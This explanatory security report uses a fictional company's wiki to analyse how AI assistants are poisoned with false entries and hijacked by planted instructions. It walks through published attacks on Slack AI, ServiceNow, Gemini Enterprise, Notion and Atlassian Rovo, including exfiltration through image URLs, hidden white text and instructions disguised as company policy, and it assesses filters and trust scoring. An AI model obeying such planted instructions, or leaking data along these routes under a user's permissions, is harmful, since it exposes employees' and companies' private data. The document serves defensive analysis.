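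In another version, the researchers changed the details of an existing entry instead of adding new ones. Three models accepted the change in 97–100% of trials, even when they could see the entry before and after the change, because edits to existing entries are normal in software development. This is the nearest published parallel to a contractor rewriting a line on an established page. However, the attacker in Oracle Poisoning has write access to a database, which a contractor with wiki edit rights would not normally have.

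### Experiments with ordinary contributor rights

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the same rights as any user of a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia. The attacker targeted deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report. The researchers first identified pages that these agents repeatedly retrieved for questions on the same topic. They then simulated adding text to one of these pages by inserting it into the search results, which left the real page unchanged.

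Adding about 13 words was enough to get an invented product or business mentioned in some of the agents' reports. Across three agents, the planted text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of reports mentioned the invented name, or 22–37% of all runs. In a harder test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete discussion threads on up to three pages. Although the added text was less than 4% of what the agents read, 18–31% of reports still mentioned the invented name. A paragraph at the bottom of a long wiki page could have a similar effect.

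Here too, the agents mentioned a more plausible invention more often. When planted text reached them, they mentioned an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30% of reports, but an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100%. All the agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft, moderators of online communities about medical supplements said that people were already planting such content there, and changed their rules. Those attacks were on public forums, not company workspaces.

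The experiments differ in what they allow the attacker to do.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Who could do this at Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Create a document and share it with staff | Anyone who can add and share pages |
| Zou and colleagues | Add several passages for each question | Anyone who can add pages |
| Lu and colleagues | Add one document for each question | Anyone who can add pages |
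| Zhurekbay and colleagues | Add one passage of up to 100 words | Anyone who can add pages, or submit a form that the assistant reads |
| Zhang and colleagues | Add text to an existing public page | Anyone with edit rights, though on a different kind of site |
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | Add, change or delete database entries | A developer, or an application with broad rights |

Only Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let the attacker overwrite a true record. In the other studies, the planted text usually had to compete with the truth, so their success rates may underestimate what an attacker who can remove it would achieve. Small collections and generous scoring inflate some of the same rates. No experiment has a contractor replace a correct sentence on a company wiki page to measure how often a commercial assistant repeats the false one. The experiments therefore establish that ordinary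 edit rights are enough to mislead an assistant, but they do not provide a success rate that Dunmore could apply to its own wiki.

### Hard cases

Suppose that Dunmore's supplier changed banks in March and nobody updated the page, so the assistant gives the finance manager the old account number. The effect is the same as if the contractor had deliberately typed a false one. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models with damaged reference material and found that factual errors and contradictions did far more harm than mistyped numbers. Moderate contradictions could also do more harm than obvious ones. The result for mistyped numbers should not reassure Dunmore much, because RAGStress used multiple-choice questions, in which the right option may remain recognisable, while a payment with one wrong digit may fail or go to a stranger.

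When an accountant finally corrects the page, the accountant will write that the old number no longer applies and give a new one. A false update would be worded the same way, so Dunmore has to check who made the change or telephone the supplier.

Planted instructions are just as hard to define by their wording, because many legitimate pages consist mostly of instructions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a sales summary written according to a tutorial in the company's files. The assistant must follow the tutorial to complete the task, so a rule that models must never obey retrieved text would make them less useful. A better test is whether the user's request covers the action. The finance manager who asks an agent to pay a supplier by the usual procedure has asked it to follow the approval steps on the supplier page. An instruction to email the supplier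 list to an outside address is not part of that request.

This test is harder to apply if the contractor deletes the step that requires a second person to approve large payments. The page would then describe Dunmore's procedure incompletely, but it would contain no command aimed at the assistant. An assistant that answers questions would describe the procedure wrongly, and an agent would make large payments without the second approval. The deletion belongs with false statements because the agent goes wrong by doing what the finance manager asked, but it can do as much harm as a planted instruction.

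Finally, the contractor may not know what the text contains. Suppose a contractor copies a troubleshooting guide from a web forum, and the guide includes an instruction to AI systems in white text on a white background. Whoever wrote the post meant to mislead an assistant but may never have heard of Dunmore, and the page's edit history will show the contractor's name. A contractor can also add false statements unknowingly. They might ask a deep-research agent to recommend software, receive a report that relies on a poisoned forum thread, and paste it into the wiki, where it looks like the company's own advice. A background check on the contractor would not have prevented either case, because the contractor did nothing dishonest.

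## Why an assistant that respects permissions can still be misused

Dunmore's contractor cannot open the payroll files, and vendors say that adding an AI assistant does not change this. Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly* says that agents in Rovo, the company's assistant for Confluence and the task tracker Jira, "can only access and act on information" that the user already has permission to see or modify. Notion's *AI governance and security* likewise says that the company's AI features follow the permissions of the person using them, so its models cannot reach anything that person couldn't.

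This is a strong protection. A sales trainee at Dunmore who asks for the board papers gets nothing, however they word the request, because the software drops those passages before the model receives them. Dunmore also doesn't need a second set of rules for AI, since employees could have learned anything the assistant tells them by opening the page. If something does go wrong, the damage is limited to what one person can access.

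The published attacks are consistent with the vendors' claim. In the demonstrations described below, the assistants read only what their users were allowed to read. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the data at risk in Rovo was limited to what the victim could already reach, and that nobody showed a way to bypass permissions across the whole organisation.

The claim has exceptions. Notion's Custom Agents have their own permissions, which can exceed those of the people using them. Atlassian says that when an automation rule starts a Rovo agent, the agent can retrieve whatever the rule's "connecting" user may read. Suppose Dunmore had a rule that started an agent whenever the supplier page changed, with the IT manager as the connecting user. Any edit the contractor made to that page, even correcting a typo, would then start an agent that could retrieve whatever the IT manager may read.

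Even without these exceptions, the claim covers only what the assistant reads and for whom, not who wrote the text it follows or where it may send what it has read.

### Four premises

The argument that permission checks leave this risk open has four premises:

1. The assistant acts with the authority of the person asking.
2. It reads pages that less trusted people can edit.
3. It may obey instructions in what it reads.
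4. It can change something or send data out.

If all four are true, an agent can carry out a contractor's instructions with a manager's permissions. At Dunmore, the contractor could leave an instruction on the supplier page to copy salaries from the payroll files to a page in the Finance teamspace. The finance manager then asks an agent to prepare the month's payments, and the agent retrieves the supplier page and follows the instruction. The contractor reads the salaries in the teamspace, although the agent has opened and edited only pages that the finance manager is allowed to open and edit.

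A little set notation shows why the permission check doesn't prevent this. Let R(m) be the pages the manager can read, R(c) the pages the contractor can read, and E(c) the pages the contractor can edit. The vendor guarantees that everything the assistant reads for the manager is in R(m). To steal data, the contractor needs two conditions to hold:

E(c) ∩ R(m) ≠ ∅  and  R(m) \ R(c) ≠ ∅.

The first condition is that the contractor can edit at least one page that the manager can read. Dunmore has 300 such pages. The second is that the manager can read something the contractor can't, such as the payroll files. The vendor's guarantee is compatible with both conditions. A company could avoid the first only by never letting a contractor edit a page that a manager can read, which would defeat much of the purpose of a shared wiki.

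The contractor could also exploit the access of people other than the manager. Each time the assistant reads the page to answer a different person's question, it may follow the planted instruction with that person's permissions. The contractor could therefore reach anything that any of these people can open, although each attempt is limited to what one of them can open.

A dishonest contractor can cause trouble without AI, for example by putting a link to a fake login page on the wiki. But that attack depends on a colleague clicking the link, which a careful person might refuse to do. With an assistant, the colleague only has to ask an ordinary question. In the Rovo attacks, according to The Hacker News, the person with the permissions never chose to send the data anywhere.

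The argument applies to planted instructions. A false statement can do harm without premises 3 and 4.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew about a similar problem, called the confused deputy, long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the idea with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

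Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

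The permission system worked as intended, since the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer, with no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler specify which authority to use. If it requested the billing file under the customer's authority, the operating system would block the request.

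Hardy found this repair clumsy because some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. He preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they could not give it one for the billing file because they would not have one.

Notion's Custom Agents closely match Hardy's compiler because they have their own permissions and an outsider's edit can trigger them. The finance manager's personal assistant is slightly different because all its authority comes from the finance manager, who also starts the task. The contractor only leaves text for it to find. Hardy calls the corresponding weakness in older systems the "companion problem". People lend their authority to every program they run, which allows for Trojan horses, programs that appear useful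 while secretly doing harm. An honestly built assistant can behave like a Trojan horse after reading a planted instruction.

Hardy's remedies are difficult to apply to a language model. One part of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging notes, so a programmer could give each part the right authority. A language model chooses all its actions by the same process, from a single sequence containing both the manager's request and the contractor's text, so it has no separate code for acting on the contractor's text.

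### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers users of these tools a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He lists three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control, including a wiki page that a contractor can edit. Willison writes that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three features into sending out private data.

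The confused deputy and the trifecta correspond to the four premises as follows.

| Premise | Confused deputy | Lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts with the asker's authority | The program has more authority than the attacker | Access to private data |
| It reads pages that less trusted people can edit | The attacker can give the program a file name | Exposure to untrusted content |
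| It may obey what it reads | The program writes to whatever file the attacker names | Not one of the three features, but Willison's reason why they are dangerous together |
| It can change something or send data out | The program overwrites the billing file | Ability to communicate externally |

The two ideas cover different harms. The trifecta is only about theft, whereas Tymshare's compiler destroyed a file and sent nothing to anyone. If Dunmore cut its agent off from the internet, the agent would lack the third feature but could still delete the approval steps from the supplier page or copy payroll data to a page the contractor can open. Willison's test is therefore a good guide to the risk of data leaving the company, but an agent that passes it can still do damage inside.

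### Acting with the asker's authority: ServiceNow

The clearest evidence about authority is an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, which the security company AppOmni described in November 2025. Many large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets. The researcher, Aaron Costello, gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that summarised and categorised tickets and another that could read, create and update records.

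Costello then created an account that could submit tickets but could not read other people's. From this account he submitted a ticket with a planted instruction in its description: any agent reading the ticket should copy the contents of a different, restricted ticket into this one, getting help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, that agent recruited the second, which copied the restricted text into the ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it.

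AppOmni explains that Now Assist agents by default have the privileges of the person who started the task, regardless of the privileges of whoever wrote the planted text. Agents limited to the ticket author's rights could not have opened the restricted ticket, but they would also have been of little use to the administrator, who needs them to work on everyone's tickets.

No data left ServiceNow in this test, because the attacker already had an account there. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator and, where email was available, to email the contents of records outside. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

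ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, leaving customers to protect themselves through their settings. According to The Hacker News, Now Assist by default puts agents into the same team and lets them find one another, which is how the ticket-reading agent could call on the more powerful one. But the attack works only if the agents can use their tools without asking a person for approval.

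An outsider may not even need an account that employees would recognise. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Willison summarises a 2025 demonstration against Atlassian's server for connecting outside AI tools. Someone outside the company submitted a support ticket containing a planted instruction. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the instruction ran with the employee's privileges. The researchers could make the tool put internal data in the outsider's ticket or alter the company's records.

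### Reading what other people can edit: Slack and Gemini Enterprise

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported an early attack of this kind on Slack's AI assistant in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. The victim had saved an API key, which is a password for software, in a private channel that the attacker could not open.

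When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieved both messages. It followed the attacker's instruction and answered with a false error message containing a link whose web address included the key. Web servers normally log the addresses people request, so if the victim clicked, the attacker could read the key in the log. The answer cited the victim's private message as its source, but not the attacker's post.

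Slack at first replied that all members were meant to be able to search public channels. This was correct, but it did not address what an attacker's message in a public channel could make the assistant do. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the next day. Slack's owner, Salesforce, told SC Media that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data (*Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*).

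In December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's email, calendars and documents to answer employees' questions. Unlike the Slack attack, GeminiJack did not need the victim to click a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the steps.

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a Google Doc, a calendar event or an email, and shares or sends it.
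2. An employee makes a routine search, such as one for the company's budgets, and Gemini retrieves the attacker's text along with genuine documents.
3. Gemini follows the instruction and searches everything the employee can read for terms chosen by the attacker.
4. Gemini adds an image to its answer. The image's web address is on the attacker's server and contains the results of the search.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the results to the attacker.

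Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything. The attacker could ask for documents containing words such as "salary" or "confidential" without knowing what the company stored. The employee also received the budget information they had asked for, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, so the answer would have looked normal.

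Of these demonstrations, GeminiJack is the closest to Dunmore's situation. The attack needed only a shared document, which nobody had to open, and it began when someone asked the assistant an ordinary question. It is also among the best confirmed, because Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that Google had mitigated the flaw.

Noma reported the problem in mid-2025, and Google resolved it by November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval system and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. But Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Gemini is now less likely to follow instructions in shared documents, or whether Google has mainly closed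 the route by which the data left.

### Obeying what it reads: Notion in 2025

In each of these attacks, the model followed instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Willison points out that this readiness to follow instructions also makes language models useful.

Notion's first agents, released in September 2025, are a simple example. Within days, the security company CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make one act against its user's interests. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a file disguised as a customer feedback report. Its hidden text resembled an internal work procedure, with steps for uploading client data. The user added the PDF to Notion and asked for a summary.

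The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read a list of clients and put their names and the annual revenue from each into a web address. It then submitted the address to Notion's web search tool, which passed the data to the attacker. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, observed that the tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, and suggested removing its ability to accept addresses as a short-term fix.

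Notion responded on 22 September that it had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files, and that users would now have to approve suspicious links and links written by the model. Administrators could also turn off web access for agents.

Demonstrations such as this one prove that a model can obey planted text, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers could try different wordings and publish the one that worked. Claude Sonnet 4 has also had several successors. For an attacker, though, a low success rate may be enough. If an instruction works with probability p each time and comes up in n separate tasks, the chance that it works at least once is

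1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of following a planted instruction on each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 tasks is about 64%. This assumes that the tasks are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that ignores an instruction once will often ignore it again.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took a bleaker view of the Notion case that September. On his blog, Schneier on Security, he called prompt injection "an existential problem" for AI and said that no agentic system was secure against it. The evidence supports this if "secure" means that no attack can ever succeed, but it doesn't follow that all systems are equally easy to attack.

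### Finding a way out: Notion in 2026 and Atlassian Rovo

Willison noted in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers had reported, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. The model might still follow the attacker's instructions, but it could no longer send anything out. This works as long as the vendor has found every route.

Notion's new approval step did not prevent every data leak. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which a user uploaded a job applicant's résumé and asked for help updating a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the résumé made the assistant collect everything in the tracker and add an image to the page, with the collected text in the image's web address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit and the user's browser had already tried to load the image,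 so the data was sent regardless of the user's answer.

The tracker contained salary expectations, comments on candidates, details of the role and diversity hiring goals. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for Notion. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion then contacted the researchers to say that the report had not reached its own team, and fixed the flaw that night.

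PromptArmor also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail could leak data through images in the same way. The confirmed fix was for the assistant's edits to documents, and PromptArmor's timeline does not include one for Notion Mail. The risk there was smaller because the drafting assistant appeared to read only the pages that the user named.

An Atlassian administrator could believe that the route was already closed. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes a user who uploaded a guide to managing a task backlog and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The guide contained a hidden instruction. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address, and opened the address. No one had to approve this. A user who came back to the chat later would see only Rovo's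 suggestions for the tickets.

The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search. According to PromptArmor, the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo could still use its tool for opening search results, which could open any address Rovo had put together itself. The Hacker News notes that Atlassian doesn't say on its page about the setting whether the setting is supposed to cover such requests.

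PromptArmor had reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian gave it a case number, but PromptArmor says it followed up twice and heard nothing more, and that Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its report. The Hacker News found no update to the report by 8 August, and the flaw's status since then is unconfirmed. PromptArmor is also the only source for the finding that the attack works with web search off.

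The security company Varonis discovered a second Rovo flaw, which it describes in *RovoBlast* (2026). The attacker's instruction was in a link rather than in a file or page. An employee who clicked the link opened Rovo with the attacker's request already filled in, and Rovo carried it out with the employee's permissions. In tests, Varonis obtained a private API key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid a bounty of $6,000. Neither security company says whether that fix affected the attack through uploaded files.

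Varonis concludes from its work on several assistants that an assistant can sometimes leak data without direct access to the internet. Its example is SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack could steal emails, calendar data and files after one click. Copilot could not reach the internet, but the data got out through the victim's browser and Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

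Turning off web search alone may therefore not rule out Premise 4. An assistant can also send data through an image, a link or a page-opening tool, and in ServiceNow it could pass data to the attacker through an ordinary support ticket. Closing these routes can still block particular attacks, as the fixes by Notion and Slack did.

### How closely the tests match a contractor's page

The demonstrations differ in how the planted text reached the assistant, which matters when applying them to a company like Dunmore.

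| Product | Where the planted text was | What the victim did | Equivalent at Dunmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | A public channel in the victim's workspace | Asked a question, then clicked a link | The contractor posts in a channel nobody reads |
| ServiceNow (2025) | A support ticket from a low-privileged user | Used an agent on the ticket | The contractor reports a fault to the IT department |
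| Gemini Enterprise (2025) | A shared document, calendar event or email | Made a routine search | The contractor shares a document with the finance team |
| Notion (2025) | An uploaded PDF | Asked for a summary | An accountant uploads a supplier's report |
| Notion (2026) | An uploaded résumé | Asked for help updating a page | A manager uploads a job application |
| Atlassian Rovo (2026) | An uploaded file | Asked for help with tickets | An engineer uploads a guide found online |

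In the attacks on Slack, ServiceNow and Gemini Enterprise, the attacker got the text into the system without the victim uploading anything, although the ServiceNow administrator chose to use an agent on the ticket that contained it. The two Notion attacks and the Rovo file attack relied on the victim uploading a file. PromptArmor says a Notion page or a support ticket could carry the instruction just as well, but it has not shown this in its published tests.

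The upload tests are easier for the attacker in one respect, because an uploaded file is certain to reach the model, while a wiki page has to be retrieved first. The difference is small for Dunmore's contractor, who can edit a page that already comes up whenever someone asks about the supplier. Uploads may also have faced more checks than pages did. At the time of the résumé test, Notion scanned uploaded documents for malicious instructions. PromptArmor didn't try to get past that scan, and thought Notion pages went unscanned. Notion now says it also scans the results its tools return to the model.

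None of these tests used a contractor's account with edit rights to an established wiki page, so they support that scenario only indirectly. Gemini Enterprise followed instructions in a document that someone else had shared, and ServiceNow's agents used an administrator's rights to carry out a low-privileged user's instruction.

AppOmni, PromptArmor, Varonis and Noma, the companies behind these findings, also sell security products, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples and labels. AppOmni's article about its attack advertises the company's product for monitoring AI agents. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' software, calls its Rovo attack "zero-click", although The Hacker News points out that the victim still had to give Rovo the file and make a request.

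However, the affected vendors have confirmed or acted on most of the security companies' findings. Google confirmed the account of GeminiJack, and ServiceNow acknowledged the behaviour that AppOmni described. Notion fixed the image flaw within a day of learning about it. Atlassian fixed the flaw in Rovo links and paid for the report. The Rovo attack through an uploaded file has no such confirmation, so it deserves more caution than the others.

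### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed attack in which someone planted instructions for an AI assistant in a real company's internal workspace.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use the technique against AI agents. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Copilot. The headline's references to hackers and a campaign do not by themselves establish that anyone has attacked a real company, or that the methods work through a page in a shared workspace.

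The lack of confirmed cases is only limited reassurance, because such an attack would be easy to miss. The assistant works under the victim's name and opens only files the victim is allowed to open, so the access records look like an employee's normal use of AI. In the Gemini Enterprise attack, the victim also got a useful answer, and in the Rovo attack, the theft left no visible trace in the chat. Dunmore would be more likely to notice an attack if it recorded every web address its assistant requested and someone reviewed the list.

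## Whether filters and stronger models catch planted content

Restricting who can edit a wiki makes it less useful. If Dunmore's contractor had to ask an accountant to make every change to the supplier page, the software project would slow down and the page would go out of date. It would be simpler if the assistant could recognise and ignore planted text. The vendor could then solve the problem once for all its customers, and Dunmore could keep its current permissions.

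Developers have tried to defend against planted content by scanning passages with a filter before the model reads them, training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scoring how far to trust whoever wrote a passage. All three methods work better against a stranger's crude instruction than against a contractor's change to an account number.

### Filters and training

A filter is usually a small, separate model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each passage, and the software removes any that score above a threshold. Vendors like filters because they can add one without changing the main model.

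The filter's threshold is hard to set. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless passages, the assistant would lose about 200 genuine passages from Dunmore's index of 20,000, and staff would get incomplete answers without knowing why. A higher threshold would bring those passages back but let more planted text through.

*INFUSE* (2026) found that classifiers designed for conversations performed poorly on text planted in an agent's working environment. The study tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 kinds of attack, for a total of 41,824 runs. Strengthening the agent's own instructions helped more than any other single defence in the study, although its effect on the agent's ordinary work varied from model to model. Agents rarely refused a planted instruction openly, so a user would seldom learn that someone had attempted an attack.

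Training avoids the threshold problem. The developer shows the model many documents containing planted commands and rewards it for carrying on with the user's task. However, the model learns only from attacks the developer already knows about.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can reword the text after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. In some tests, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. In others, the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

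Some of the 12 defences deal with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table covers defences against planted instructions.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
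| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A filter scans the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A filter scans the text | 71% |
| MELON | The software runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

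Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A filter cannot block such text without also blocking many genuine procedures, and Dunmore's supplier page is a list of required steps like these.

Nasr and colleagues tested filters under conditions that favored the attackers. The search program could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a contractor could not, and had no tight limit on computing power. They still recommend filters as "useful—but limited", because a filter stops unsophisticated attackers at little cost.

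### Results for models released in 2026

Models have improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model controlled a web browser. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included.

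A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Neither setting is much like a wiki assistant, so Dunmore could not tell from these figures how its own assistant would perform.

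The hardest recent test is in Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a task, such as booking a tutor, and an attacker plants text in the last result that a tool returns. The attack succeeds if the text makes the model call an unrelated tool, such as one that records a health reading, with almost exactly the details the attacker specified.

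Sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two, wrote the attacks. Each agent could try 20 versions per scenario, for a total of 320. After each try, the agent received feedback on how close it had come to succeeding. The agents shared notes and could look up one another's best attempts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

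| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These rates are much higher than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the tests are too different to rank the models. Kurakin and colleagues allowed many more attempts and switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. They also deliberately chose harmless goals. A model that has started following planted text might still refuse to email out a password because the request looks like theft, but a harmless goal gives it no such reason to refuse. The results may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could steal payroll files. They are more relevant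 to an agent filling in a payment form, where the attacker's goal would not look harmful either.

In a smaller test with Google's outside protections turned on, attacking agents built on the weaker GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

Attacking agents that ran on older Gemini models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Argon did better against itself, partly because it was good at making the unrelated action look necessary for the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that better models also make better attackers, and that companies should not rely on a hardened model alone.

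Dunmore's contractor could get some of the feedback these attacks depend on. With access to Notion's AI features, the contractor could edit the supplier page, ask the assistant about the supplier and see what it did. Hundreds of edits would stand out in the page history, but the contractor could test them in a private Notion workspace, which Dunmore cannot see, and then make a single edit to the real page.

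### How small failure rates add up

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show what repetition does. In Gray Swan's test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that they are independent, puts the chance of at least one success in 10 at

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

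| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is close for 10 attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some scenarios were hard to break even with repeated attempts. Even so, an attack with a seemingly small chance of success on one attempt was more likely than not to succeed at least once in 100.

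The formula can also underestimate the attackers' success rate. If each attempt against Gemini 4 Argon had been independent, a 13% success rate after 150 attempts would have grown to about 26% after 320, but the measured rate was 34%. The attacking agents learned from their failures, so their later attempts were better.

At Dunmore, the assistant might read the supplier page 20 times a week, or 1,000 times in a working year. The 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. If attempts were independent, that would give a 74% chance of at least one success in 1,000. The real chance would probably be lower if the planted text never changed, but the contractor could reword it during the year.

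### Trust scores and the verified insider

A trust score takes into account who wrote the text, which a filter for suspicious wording ignores. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, designed a trust-scoring system for the long-term memory where an agent saves notes for later tasks. Before the agent stores a note, MemSentry accepts it, holds it for a person to review, or automatically blocks it. A company could check wiki edits in much the same way.

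MemSentry gives each source a trust value, T. An unverified outsider gets 0, an outside partner with a verified identity gets 0.5, and an employee who has signed in securely gets 1. It then calculates a risk score:

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30s + 0.20a + 0.15d + 0.10r.

Here, s is how dangerous the content looks, a is how much of what the content affects is outside the author's authority, d is the projected damage to the company's security, and r is the share of the company's systems the content could affect. Each runs from 0 to 1. MemSentry quarantines anything with a score of 0.70 or more.

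When T is 1, the first term is zero. The projected damage is also zero, because MemSentry multiplies it by (1 − T). Even if every remaining term were at its maximum, the score would be

0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60.

A fully trusted person therefore can't reach the quarantine threshold, whatever they write.

Roy and Basu tested this with 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4. They attributed them all to one verified insider in a simulated company with 20 systems, and raised the share of systems the insider had authority over from 0% to 100%. They also compared four classifiers for judging how dangerous the content looked. The table shows how often MemSentry made the right decision.

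| Correct decision | No authority | Authority over half the systems | Full authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | About 49% | About 99% |
| Review, with the best classifier | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Review, with the worst classifier | 100% | 50% | 3% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no authority, the insider could not get even a harmless note accepted automatically. As the insider's authority grew, MemSentry accepted more harmless notes, but also more notes that a person should have checked. With the worst classifier and full authority, it sent only 3% of the notes that needed checking to a reviewer. It never quarantined anything.

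Roy and Basu say the last result is deliberate. MemSentry sends a trusted insider's dangerous notes to a reviewer because automatic blocking could stop an employee from doing legitimate work. The system caught every attack from unverified outsiders, but only because its rules quarantine everything they send.

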